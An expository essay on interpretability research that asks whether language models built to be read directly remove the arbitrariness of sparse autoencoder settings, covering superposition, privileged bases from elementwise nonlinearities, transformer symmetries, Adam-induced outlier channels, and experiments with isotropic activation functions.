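# Whether an architectural basis removes arbitrariness or moves it into design choices

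## What is the objection, and what two things does it compare?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out by studying its weights and internal activity. To do this, they need units of explanation, which are parts that a person can understand one at a time and that together account for what the network does. In large language models, researchers have mostly looked for these units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the first one's internal activity and whose size and sparsity they choose. A smaller group builds language models whose own parts a person can read, so no second network is needed. Part of the appeal is that the explanation no longer depends on the analyst's settings. The dispute is whether this gains anything, since somebody still has to choose the readable model's width and sparsity,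 and those choices may shape its units the way the analyst's settings shape an SAE's.

### Activations, bases and superposition

For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers called the layer's activations. A list of $n$ numbers describes a vector in $n$-dimensional space, where each number is the vector's coordinate along one direction. The set of these directions is called a basis. A different basis would give a different list for the same vector, so the individual numbers are worth studying only if something distinguishes their directions from others.

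Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain the point with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. Multiply every embedding $x$ by an invertible matrix $M$, and replace the weights $W$ that read the embeddings by $WM^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

$$(WM^{-1})(Mx) = Wx.$$

The new model computes exactly what the old one did, although the entries of its embeddings can be completely different. Those entries depend on an arbitrary choice of basis, and Elhage and colleagues call such a basis non-privileged. An elementwise nonlinearity, a function that acts on each entry separately, prevents the cancellation for all but a few special matrices, such as those that only reorder the entries. The usual example is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A layer with a ReLU has a privileged basis, meaning that some operation in the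 network treats that basis differently from its rotations. Elhage and colleagues generally use "neuron" only for the directions of a privileged basis.

A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but often they don't. The main suspected cause is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can give each feature its own nearly perpendicular direction if it tolerates some interference, which is low when each feature is absent from most inputs because features are then seldom present together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny model that had to represent five features in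 two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model learned to represent the two most important and drop the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

Neurons in such a layer are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So although the layer has a special basis, a person who reads it neuron by neuron learns little.

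### The sparse autoencoder and its settings

An SAE is a way of searching for the feature directions themselves. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries, into a list $f(x)$ with $m$ entries, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

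$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Each of the $m$ entries is a latent. Column $i$ of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the function $\sigma$ keeps latents at or above zero. Leaving aside an auxiliary term that some designs add, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

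where the first part is the reconstruction error and $S$ grows as more latents are active, or as they are more strongly active. A common choice for $S$ is the L1 norm, which here is just the sum of the latents' activations.

The analyst chooses both the dictionary size $m$ and the weight $\lambda$ on the sparsity penalty. The dictionary size sets the shape of the two matrices, so it has to be fixed before training starts. Training cannot find a good value for $\lambda$, because the loss is always smallest at $\lambda = 0$. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, so the analyst chooses $k$ instead of $\lambda$.

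Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. The squared reconstruction error fell with each increase in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so there was no natural point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons, and focused their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

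According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), each SAE design also contains a hidden assumption about how features lie in the data, and an SAE may miss features that do not fit that assumption. ReLU encoders suit features that a linear boundary can separate, while TopK encoders suit features that differ in angle.

### How far the settings decide the units

Early on, some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's true features regardless of the details. Leask and colleagues make this hope precise by calling units canonical if the list of them is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be split further. They test completeness and atomicity separately.

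A method called SAE stitching tests for completeness by inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the latent duplicates something already there and can replace the latents it resembles. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method sorts latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, but this is a mild result on its own, since the largest dictionary might be the best list.

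That way out fails because the sparsity penalty can favour latents that are not atomic. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, describes a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary of nine, one per combination, needs only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each active at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 rebuilds the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the composite has a lower penalty. A larger SAE may therefore use its extra latents for combinations.

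To look for this in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, with about four meta-latents active per direction. A latent for "Einstein" decomposed into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which suggests that some latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents found in smaller ones.

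The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the list of meta-latents may leave out much of what defines the Einstein latent. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE also has its own dictionary size and sparsity level, so we can't be sure that "scientist" is an atom either. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no very large SAEs. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise analysts to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

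SAEs trained with the same settings can still learn different dictionaries. The research group EleutherAI trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random initial weights differed. Latents come in no particular order, so the group matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. It counted a latent as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. About 53% of the latents were shared. Adding a third SAE to the comparison reduced the proportion of latents found only in the first from 47% to 35%. Wider SAEs overlapped less than narrow ones.

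*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the later paper version, keeps this design and threshold, and specifies that the encoder and decoder pairings must match a latent to the same partner. It reports that 42% of latents are shared between two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, and 30% between two with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Some unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test, yet its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was 0.10. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs did, so the degree of instability depends on the analyst's sparsity rule.

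This is relevant to uniqueness, the remaining part of the definition, because even an analyst who could justify every setting would get one of many possible dictionaries. It is not direct evidence about the analyst's choices, since nobody deliberates over a random seed.

Later studies make the instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, since only the decoder direction had to match and several latents could share a partner. The latents that reappeared in almost every run contributed most to the reconstruction. Masking the ones that almost never reappeared barely hurt it, even when the experimenters masked four times as many of them.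 As a group, the unstable latents spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so the difference between seeds is often in the choice of axes within a region that all the SAEs find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a geometric reason: if a concept lies along a curved surface, several sets of directions can tile the surface equally well.

The analyst also chooses how much data to use. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matching latents was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already near the reference. An analyst who tracked only reconstruction error would not notice that the units were still changing.

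The most serious evidence on the other side comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model represents any input as a sum of at most $K$ feature directions from a large, well-behaved set, or dictionary. They prove that if the inputs also contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the representations exactly, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. Their second theorem implies that an undersized SAE should still find the most common features, and that larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones.

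They tested the prediction on two models that turn texts into embeddings, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. If this holds generally, dictionary size mostly determines how far down a common list of directions the SAE gets, and the charge of arbitrariness is much weaker.

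It may not hold generally, because both models that Peng and colleagues tested produce embeddings, whereas most of the instability results come from layers inside models that generate text. The guarantee also requires a suitable sparsity level. In one of their examples, a feature for the prefix "a" got worse at medium dictionary sizes and recovered at large ones. The dip disappeared once they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. To me, dictionary size looks less damaging than Leask and colleagues feared, and the sparsity setting looks more damaging.

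### Networks built for direct reading

The other route is to train a network so that its neurons and channels can serve as the units. These units are its architectural basis, which means the network has them by construction and the explanation uses them unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this by forcing most of a language model's weights to zero during training. They then explain a behaviour with a circuit, a small set of the model's own neurons and channels and the connections between them. They warn that circuits built from SAE latents "may reflect the chosen abstractions in addition to the model's true mechanisms". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the same approach to single weights.

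Another model of this type clearly illustrates the worry. The main network in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has a width of $M = 32$ and a TopK sparsity level of $K = 8$. A TopK SAE also has a width and a $k$.

This route does not guarantee readable neurons. Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried making activations so sparse that superposition could not occur, but they gave up the approach because the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is active on A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is polysemantic and active on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens,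 for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Gao and colleagues constrain weights as well as activations and get much cleaner units, though they too find concepts spread over several nodes on harder tasks. The objection would apply even if every neuron were clean.

### The objection and the reply

Call it the relocation objection. It runs:

1. The latents of an SAE depend on settings that the analyst picks, above all the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty.
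2. Nothing in the model under study fixes those settings.
3. To the extent that a list of units depends on settings that nothing fixes, the list is arbitrary.
4. The units of a network built for direct reading depend on settings that the designer picks: the width, the nonlinearity and the sparsity constraint.
5. Nothing in the training data or the task fixes those settings either.
6. So the units of such a network are arbitrary to the same extent, and the architectural basis has only moved the arbitrary choice from the analyst to the designer.

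The reply to this objection appeals to what the model actually computes. A model computes its output from the values of its neurons and channels, whereas an SAE's latents belong to a separate network that the model never runs. Changing the SAE's dictionary therefore gives another description of the same model, while changing the model's width gives a different model, whose units we can't choose once it exists.

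The objection compares a decision about how to describe a finished network with a decision about which network to build. "Moved" is slightly inaccurate, because the dense model underneath an SAE also had a designer, who chose its width and nonlinearity. An explanation in terms of latents therefore depends on that designer's choices as well as the analyst's. The architectural route removes the analyst's choices and keeps the designer's, which were already present.

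The objector can reply that choosing 512 neurons for Bricken and colleagues' model did little harm, because nobody took those neurons for a list of what the model represents. In a network built to be read directly, the engineering choice of width also caps the number of units available to the explanation.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "arbitrary" in the third premise, which can mean three things. A setting is undetermined if the data do not fix it, idle if changing it makes no difference to the model, and unreasoned if the person who chose it gave no reason.

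Width is undetermined, since a designer can train networks of many widths on the same text. Dictionary size is also undetermined if Leask and colleagues are right, and rather less so if Peng and colleagues are. An objector who means only this has a well-supported point, but little follows from it. The number of layers in a language model is undetermined in the same way, and few people would call an account of what the fifth layer does arbitrary for that reason.

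The reply from actual computation is about idle choices, meaning choices that don't change what the model does. The choice of matrix $M$ in the embedding example is completely idle, because the model with the new axes behaves exactly like the old one. Dictionary size is also idle, because GPT-2 writes the same text whether the analyst trains a dictionary of 768 latents on it or one of 98,304. Model width is not idle, since Gao and colleagues found that widening their models improved the trade-off between how well a model predicts text and how small its circuits are.

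Whether a choice is arbitrary in the sense of being unreasoned depends on who made it. Peng and colleagues use a theorem to explain why sparsity has to suit the data, while Leask and colleagues set their similarity threshold at 0.7 for one model and 0.4 for another based on exploratory analysis. Designers of readable networks can be just as careful or careless, so this sense of "arbitrary" does little to distinguish the two routes.

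The hard case falls between undetermined and idle. Suppose a designer trains two readable models of different widths, and they make nearly the same predictions with different neurons. Width is not idle here, because the two models do different arithmetic. But someone who wanted to know how language models in general close a quotation mark would have two answers and no reason to prefer either. An analyst with two SAE dictionaries is in roughly the same position.

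## How does an architecture come to have a basis, and does the basis follow the designer's choice?

A designer who chooses ReLU for a layer also determines which directions in that layer count as neurons. Whether a layer has a basis of its own depends on which changes to the weights leave the network's output unchanged. If many sets of axes give the same output, none is more intrinsic to the network than the others.

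### What an elementwise function rules out

Take two weight matrices with nothing between them, so that the network computes $W_2W_1x$ and its hidden vector is $h = W_1x$. The cancellation that made word embeddings arbitrary works here too. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)x = W_2W_1x.$$

Now put an elementwise function $\sigma$ between the matrices, so that the network computes $W_2\,\sigma(h)$. If we replace $W_1$ by $MW_1$, the next layer receives $\sigma(Mh)$. It can undo the change only if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

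$$\sigma(Mh) = B\,\sigma(h) \quad \text{for every } h.$$

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the matrices $M$ that pass this test the intertwiner group of $\sigma$. Every invertible matrix passes when there is no nonlinearity, but with ReLU a matrix passes only if it reorders the neurons, multiplies each by a positive number, or both.

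Let $e_j$ be the vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and suppose $M$ passes with partner $B$.

- Feed in $-e_j$. ReLU turns it into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(-Me_j)$ must be zero too, and column $j$ of $M$ has no negative entries.
- Feed in $e_j$. ReLU leaves it alone, so $Be_j = \text{ReLU}(Me_j) = Me_j$, and therefore $B = M$.
- Feed in $e_i - e_j$. ReLU keeps only $e_i$, so $\text{ReLU}(Me_i - Me_j)$ must equal $Me_i$. Wherever column $i$ has a positive entry, column $j$ must have a zero in the same row.

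Each row of $M$ therefore has at most one positive entry. $M$ is invertible, so it has no all-zero rows or columns. Each row and each column must then have exactly one positive entry, so $M$ can only reorder and rescale coordinates.

A rotation by 45 degrees fails the test because it does not commute with ReLU. Let $h = (1, -1)$. Applying ReLU directly gives $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $h$ anticlockwise by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entries. Rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

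No matrix in the next layer can undo the change, whether it rotates back or does something else. It would have to send $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ to get this case right, and $(0, \sqrt{2})$ to $(1, 1)$ to get $h = (1, 1)$ right. By linearity, it would then send the rotated version of $(1, 0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$, but the correct output is $(1, 0)$, since ReLU leaves that vector unchanged.

With ReLU, the scale and order of the neurons are still arbitrary. For example, multiplying a neuron's output by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 doesn't change what the network computes. But the neurons' directions are fixed. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the matrices in ReLU's group are exactly those that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself. Conversely, any finite set of half-lines that the whole group preserves must lie along the axes. The symmetries alone therefore determine the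 neurons' axes.

Other functions allow slightly different transformations. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, allows only reordering, while a bell-shaped function also allows sign changes. None of the elementwise functions that Godfrey and colleagues list, apart from the identity, allows a general rotation.

They checked the algebra on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The later layers recovered most of the lost accuracy when the transformation came from ReLU's group, but much less when it was a random rotation.

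A second experiment used network dissection, which counts a unit as interpretable if it responds to the parts of images that show some labelled concept. Earlier work had found that single neurons pass this test more often than random mixtures of neurons do. Godfrey and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared in two image networks that had no activation function at the layer in question. They cautiously suggest that the symmetry of ReLU may justify studying neurons one at a time. At most, it justifies studying single neurons first, since a polysemantic neuron also lies on a privileged axis.

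### The parts of a transformer without such a basis

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has elementwise functions in only some of its parts. Each token has a residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens by comparing a query vector from one token with key vectors from others and using the resulting scores to average the tokens' value vectors. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, and their neurons apply an elementwise nonlinearity.

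| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Residual stream, normaliser that treats all directions alike | Any rotation |
| Residual stream, standard LayerNorm | Any rotation that leaves the all-ones vector in place |
| Query and key channels | Any invertible matrix |
| Query and key channels with rotary position encoding | Rotation and scaling within each pair of channels |
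| Value channels | Any invertible matrix |

The residual stream has so much freedom because every layer reads it and writes to it through a weight matrix. Rotating the stream, and all of those matrices to match, leaves the output unchanged. The one complication is normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer reads it. The common version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the channels, which singles out the direction in which all channels are equal. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) therefore derives a symmetry for rotations that keep this direction fixed, which is a very minor restriction in a stream with more than a thousand channels.

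Query and key channels have even more freedom because only their dot products matter. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every score the same. Value channels pass through a weighted average and then a weight matrix. Both are linear, so the weight matrix can undo a change of basis in the values. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that, for almost all weights, only these changes of basis and reorderings of the heads preserve what an attention layer computes.

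Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, removes much of the freedom to change the basis of queries and keys, but none of the freedom for values. It rotates each pair of query and key channels by an angle that depends on the token's position, and a change of basis must be compatible with these rotations. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves two free numbers per pair, one for rotation and one for scaling, so a head with 64 channels has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The designer's choice of position encoding therefore fixes which two channels belong together, but not the axes within each pair.

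Engineers already use these symmetries. *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations of the value channels that make a model easier to store at low numerical precision, and merges them into the weights so that the output does not change. *GaugeQuant* also notes that a rotation of the feed-forward neurons cannot be fully merged into the weights.

There is therefore much less reason to treat ordinary residual, query, key and value channels as a special basis than there is for ReLU neurons. Someone who labels value channel 17 of an ordinary transformer has labelled one of infinitely many axes that would serve equally well.

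### How training can single out an axis anyway

In practice, residual channels do not look interchangeable. Tim Dettmers found that a few channels in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. If features pointed in random directions, their contributions would spread over many channels, and such outliers should not occur.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier channels out of 1,280. To avoid relying on a cut-off for outliers, they measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. A vector whose features point in random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3. The activations had a much higher kurtosis in the model's own channels, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the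 researchers randomly rotated them.

They then tested the likely causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a normaliser that treats all directions alike left the outliers in place. They next considered rounding error, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the finished model's matrices barely changed its loss, so the model did not depend on its original axes. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, but their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the axes where the layers computed.

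That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language models use one called Adam, which changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Because each weight has its own $v$, the step depends on the axes. Suppose that two weights have the gradient $(2, 1)$. On the first step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is essentially the sign of each entry, so Adam moves along $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(0.71, 2.12)$. Adam again moves along $(1, 1)$, and in the original axes this is a step along $(1.41, 0)$. Plain gradient descent would follow the gradient $(2, 1)$ in both cases.

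Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the privileged basis but said they had not proved it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which has no preferred axes. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD.

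This is strong evidence for the small model, and experiments that modify Adam support the same conclusion. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising $\epsilon$, which makes the step sizes of different weights more alike, reduces outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, a variant that computes Adam's running averages in rotated axes, and finds that it almost eliminates the outliers.

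Adam also affects attention channels, where the architecture does not fix the axes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head and so computed the same function. The two transformers in each pair stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56% in relative size.

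Adam may even benefit from the usual axes. According to *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), it trains transformers less well when the space of weights is rotated. The damage was greater when rotations mixed weights from more of the network, and rotations that mixed only the weights leading into a single neuron did no harm. These results need not conflict with those of Elhage and colleagues, whose rotated models trained normally, because their rotations acted on activations between layers instead of mixing weights from the entire network.

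Adam therefore gives the residual stream a privileged basis in the broad sense, because its updates treat the channels differently from their rotations. But this privilege comes only from the training process. Once training ends, one can rotate the stream without losing anything, which is not true of ReLU neurons. High kurtosis also shows only that activity is spread unevenly over the channels, not that an outlier channel means anything to a person.

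The relocation objection was about the designer's choice of width, nonlinearity and sparsity. These results add the choice of optimiser, which most designers make for speed.

### Moving the basis on purpose

If the nonlinearity creates the basis, a designer who moves the nonlinearity should see the activations move with it. George Bird, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, tested this with a modified tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Ordinary elementwise tanh acts along the standard axes $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The modified version in Bird (2025), *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, acts along any set of $m$ evenly spread directions $b_1, \dots, b_m$:

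$$\sigma(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \tanh\bigl(\max(0,\, x\cdot b_i)\bigr)\, b_i.$$

A correction term, omitted here, keeps the function equal to tanh along each $b_i$ when the directions overlap. The main experiment used a layer of 24 neurons and 48 directions. These were the two opposite directions along each of 24 perpendicular axes, so the function was ordinary tanh on rotated axes.

The networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce an image after passing it through a hidden layer. Bird trained them on handwritten digits and small photographs. He used gradient descent with momentum, random starting weights from a normal distribution, and no normalisation, so that nothing except the tanh would favour particular axes. In the main experiment, no nonlinearity came before the layer he measured, so any clustering there had to come from training adapting the earlier weights to the tanh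 that followed.

To measure clustering, he rotated a cone through the plane containing two of the privileged directions. At each angle he recorded the share of activation vectors within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre. Before training, the share was low at every angle. After training, it rose and fell regularly, peaking where the cone passed a privileged direction. In some planes the highest and lowest shares differed by about 90% of the dataset, while in many others the share stayed near zero.

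In a control with 10 neurons and 20 directions, Bird repeated the measurement with random directions and with the standard axes. Only the privileged directions gave a clear signal. The standard axes matter in ordinary networks because designers apply the nonlinearity along them.

Clustering alone doesn't make a direction meaningful. Bird examined a few hand-picked directions in a larger autoencoder and suggested that one separates scenes with sky or water from woodland and another responds to vehicles. He calls these results preliminary because the labels are subjective and other directions in the same network showed no such pattern.

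The experiment still left open whether a network needs special directions to form clusters at all. To find out, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared the usual elementwise tanh with an isotropic version, meaning one that treats every direction alike:

$$f_{\text{elementwise}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\tanh(x\cdot e_i)\,e_i, \qquad f_{\text{isotropic}}(x) = \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

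Isotropic tanh shrinks a vector's length and keeps its direction. It agrees with elementwise tanh along the axes and differs elsewhere. For $x = (1, -1)$, elementwise tanh gives about $(0.76, -0.76)$, but rotating $x$ by 45 degrees, applying elementwise tanh and rotating back gives $(0.63, -0.63)$. Isotropic tanh gives $(0.63, -0.63)$ with or without the rotation, because it commutes with every rotation.

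Bird trained ten autoencoders, five with elementwise tanh and five with isotropic tanh, each with 18 neurons in the layer he studied. He plotted the activations that lay close to the planes between pairs of axes. In the elementwise networks, these activations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them. In the isotropic networks, they formed a smoother and more circular cloud. About 2,000 activations were close enough to plot in the isotropic networks, and typically around 200,000 in the elementwise networks late in training.

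The pattern also appeared with Leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Leaky ReLU has no upper or lower limit, so the flat ends of tanh cannot be the whole explanation. Bird attributes the beams to the function's symmetry.

The evidence is limited because the networks are small, there were five per condition, and much of the comparison rests on plots. Isotropic networks also formed some clusters in deeper autoencoders, but these mostly did not follow the axes, and Bird suspects they reflect the data. So an isotropic function removes the tendency to organise activity around the axes, but clusters can still form for other reasons.

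The result is encouraging for a designer who wants readable neurons, because the elementwise function appears to help produce separate directions. However, Bird reports preliminary signs that networks with stronger clustering reconstruct images less well. He also warns that isotropic networks could be harder to audit, since many interpretability tools search for separate clusters.

An isotropic network has no neurons in the usual sense, and Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, shows how far this goes. Consider three weight matrices with isotropic functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ between them. Any matrix factors as $W_2 = R\Lambda Q^{\top}$, where $R$ and $Q$ are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and $\Lambda$ is zero off its diagonal. The rotations pass through the isotropic functions, so, leaving out the biases,

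$$W_3\,f_2\bigl(W_2\,f_1(W_1x)\bigr) = (W_3R)\,f_2\bigl(\Lambda\,f_1(Q^{\top}W_1x)\bigr).$$

The neighbouring matrices absorb $R$ and $Q$, and the middle layer now has one connection per neuron. In an image classifier with a middle layer of 100 by 100 weights, this reduced the possible connections from 10,000 to 100. The output changed by less than 0.001%, which Bird attributes to rounding.

The classifier's computation had not become simpler, because its number of nonzero weights depended on the axes used to write it down. The same trick fails in a ReLU network because ReLU doesn't commute with the rotations. The tests show that a designer can decide whether a layer has a basis at all. They don't establish that networks in general do without neurons, since they used small image classifiers and an isotropic tanh that Bird calls a placeholder.

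### Relabelling and real choices

A designer's choice of directions makes no difference to the explanation if the surrounding weights can undo it. So Bird's experiments may not support the relocation objection, even though the activations clustered on the 48 directions the designer picked.

Write the rotated nonlinearity as $\sigma_R(h) = R\,\sigma(R^{\top}h)$: rotate into the standard axes, apply ordinary tanh, and rotate back. With free weight matrices on both sides,

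$$W_2\,\sigma_R(W_1x + b) = (W_2R)\,\sigma\bigl((R^{\top}W_1)x + R^{\top}b\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary tanh network with different weights, and its units match those of the rotated network one for one. If the unit along direction $b_7$ responds to sky in the rotated network, neuron 7 of the ordinary network responds to sky in the same way on every image. Rotating the nonlinearity changes only the direction each unit lies along, so this choice is idle in the sense defined in the first section.

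This also limits what the spotlight experiment shows. Gradient descent with momentum has no preferred axes, and normally distributed starting weights are just as likely after a rotation as before it. Every run with rotated tanh therefore has an equally likely counterpart with ordinary tanh, and the two correspond at every step of training. If activations cluster on the axes in ordinary networks, they must cluster on the new directions in the rotated ones. The experiment is good evidence that the clustering happens and that the standard axes have no special effect, but it is no evidence that the designer chose what the units represent by choosing the directions.

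The argument depends on Bird's conditions. Under Adam, the two runs would drift apart, as Singh's pairs of transformers did, because Adam would still compute its averages along the old axes. The networks could express the same functions but might learn different ones. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes this difference between equivalent networks as noise, on the grounds that their outputs are identical at the start. On that view, Adam makes the choice of axes affect what a network learns but provides no reason to prefer one set.

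Skip connections also limit the freedom because they add a layer's input to its output, which ties the two sets of axes together. Godfrey and colleagues could recover their symmetry at the end of a block with a skip connection by applying matching changes at both ends, but they found no way to recover it inside the block.

The shape of the nonlinearity is usually a real choice, but not always. Since $\tanh(z) = 2\,\text{sigmoid}(2z) - 1$, switching from tanh to sigmoid only requires doubling each unit's incoming weights and bias and adjusting the next layer to match, and each unit keeps its meaning. The surrounding weights and biases cannot compensate for a switch from tanh to ReLU, because tanh is bounded and ReLU is not. They also cannot turn elementwise tanh into isotropic tanh, because the outputs of elementwise tanh fill a cube, those of isotropic tanh fill a ball, and no linear map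 turns a cube into a ball.

The number of privileged directions also matters, since no rotation turns 25 directions into 48. Bird found that changing the number could change where activations gathered. With 25 directions in a 24-neuron layer, activations in small autoencoders gathered between the privileged directions instead of on them. With 96 directions, one network's activations also tended to lie away from the privileged directions, though the effect was diffuse. In an ordinary elementwise layer, the number of directions is tied to the layer's width.

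A designer can widen a network without changing its output by copying a neuron and splitting its outgoing weights between the two copies. Bird mentions Net2Net, an earlier method that widens networks in this way. Narrowing a layer generally changes the function, because the layer then has room for fewer distinct units. A network trained at a larger width also need not be a smaller network with copies added.

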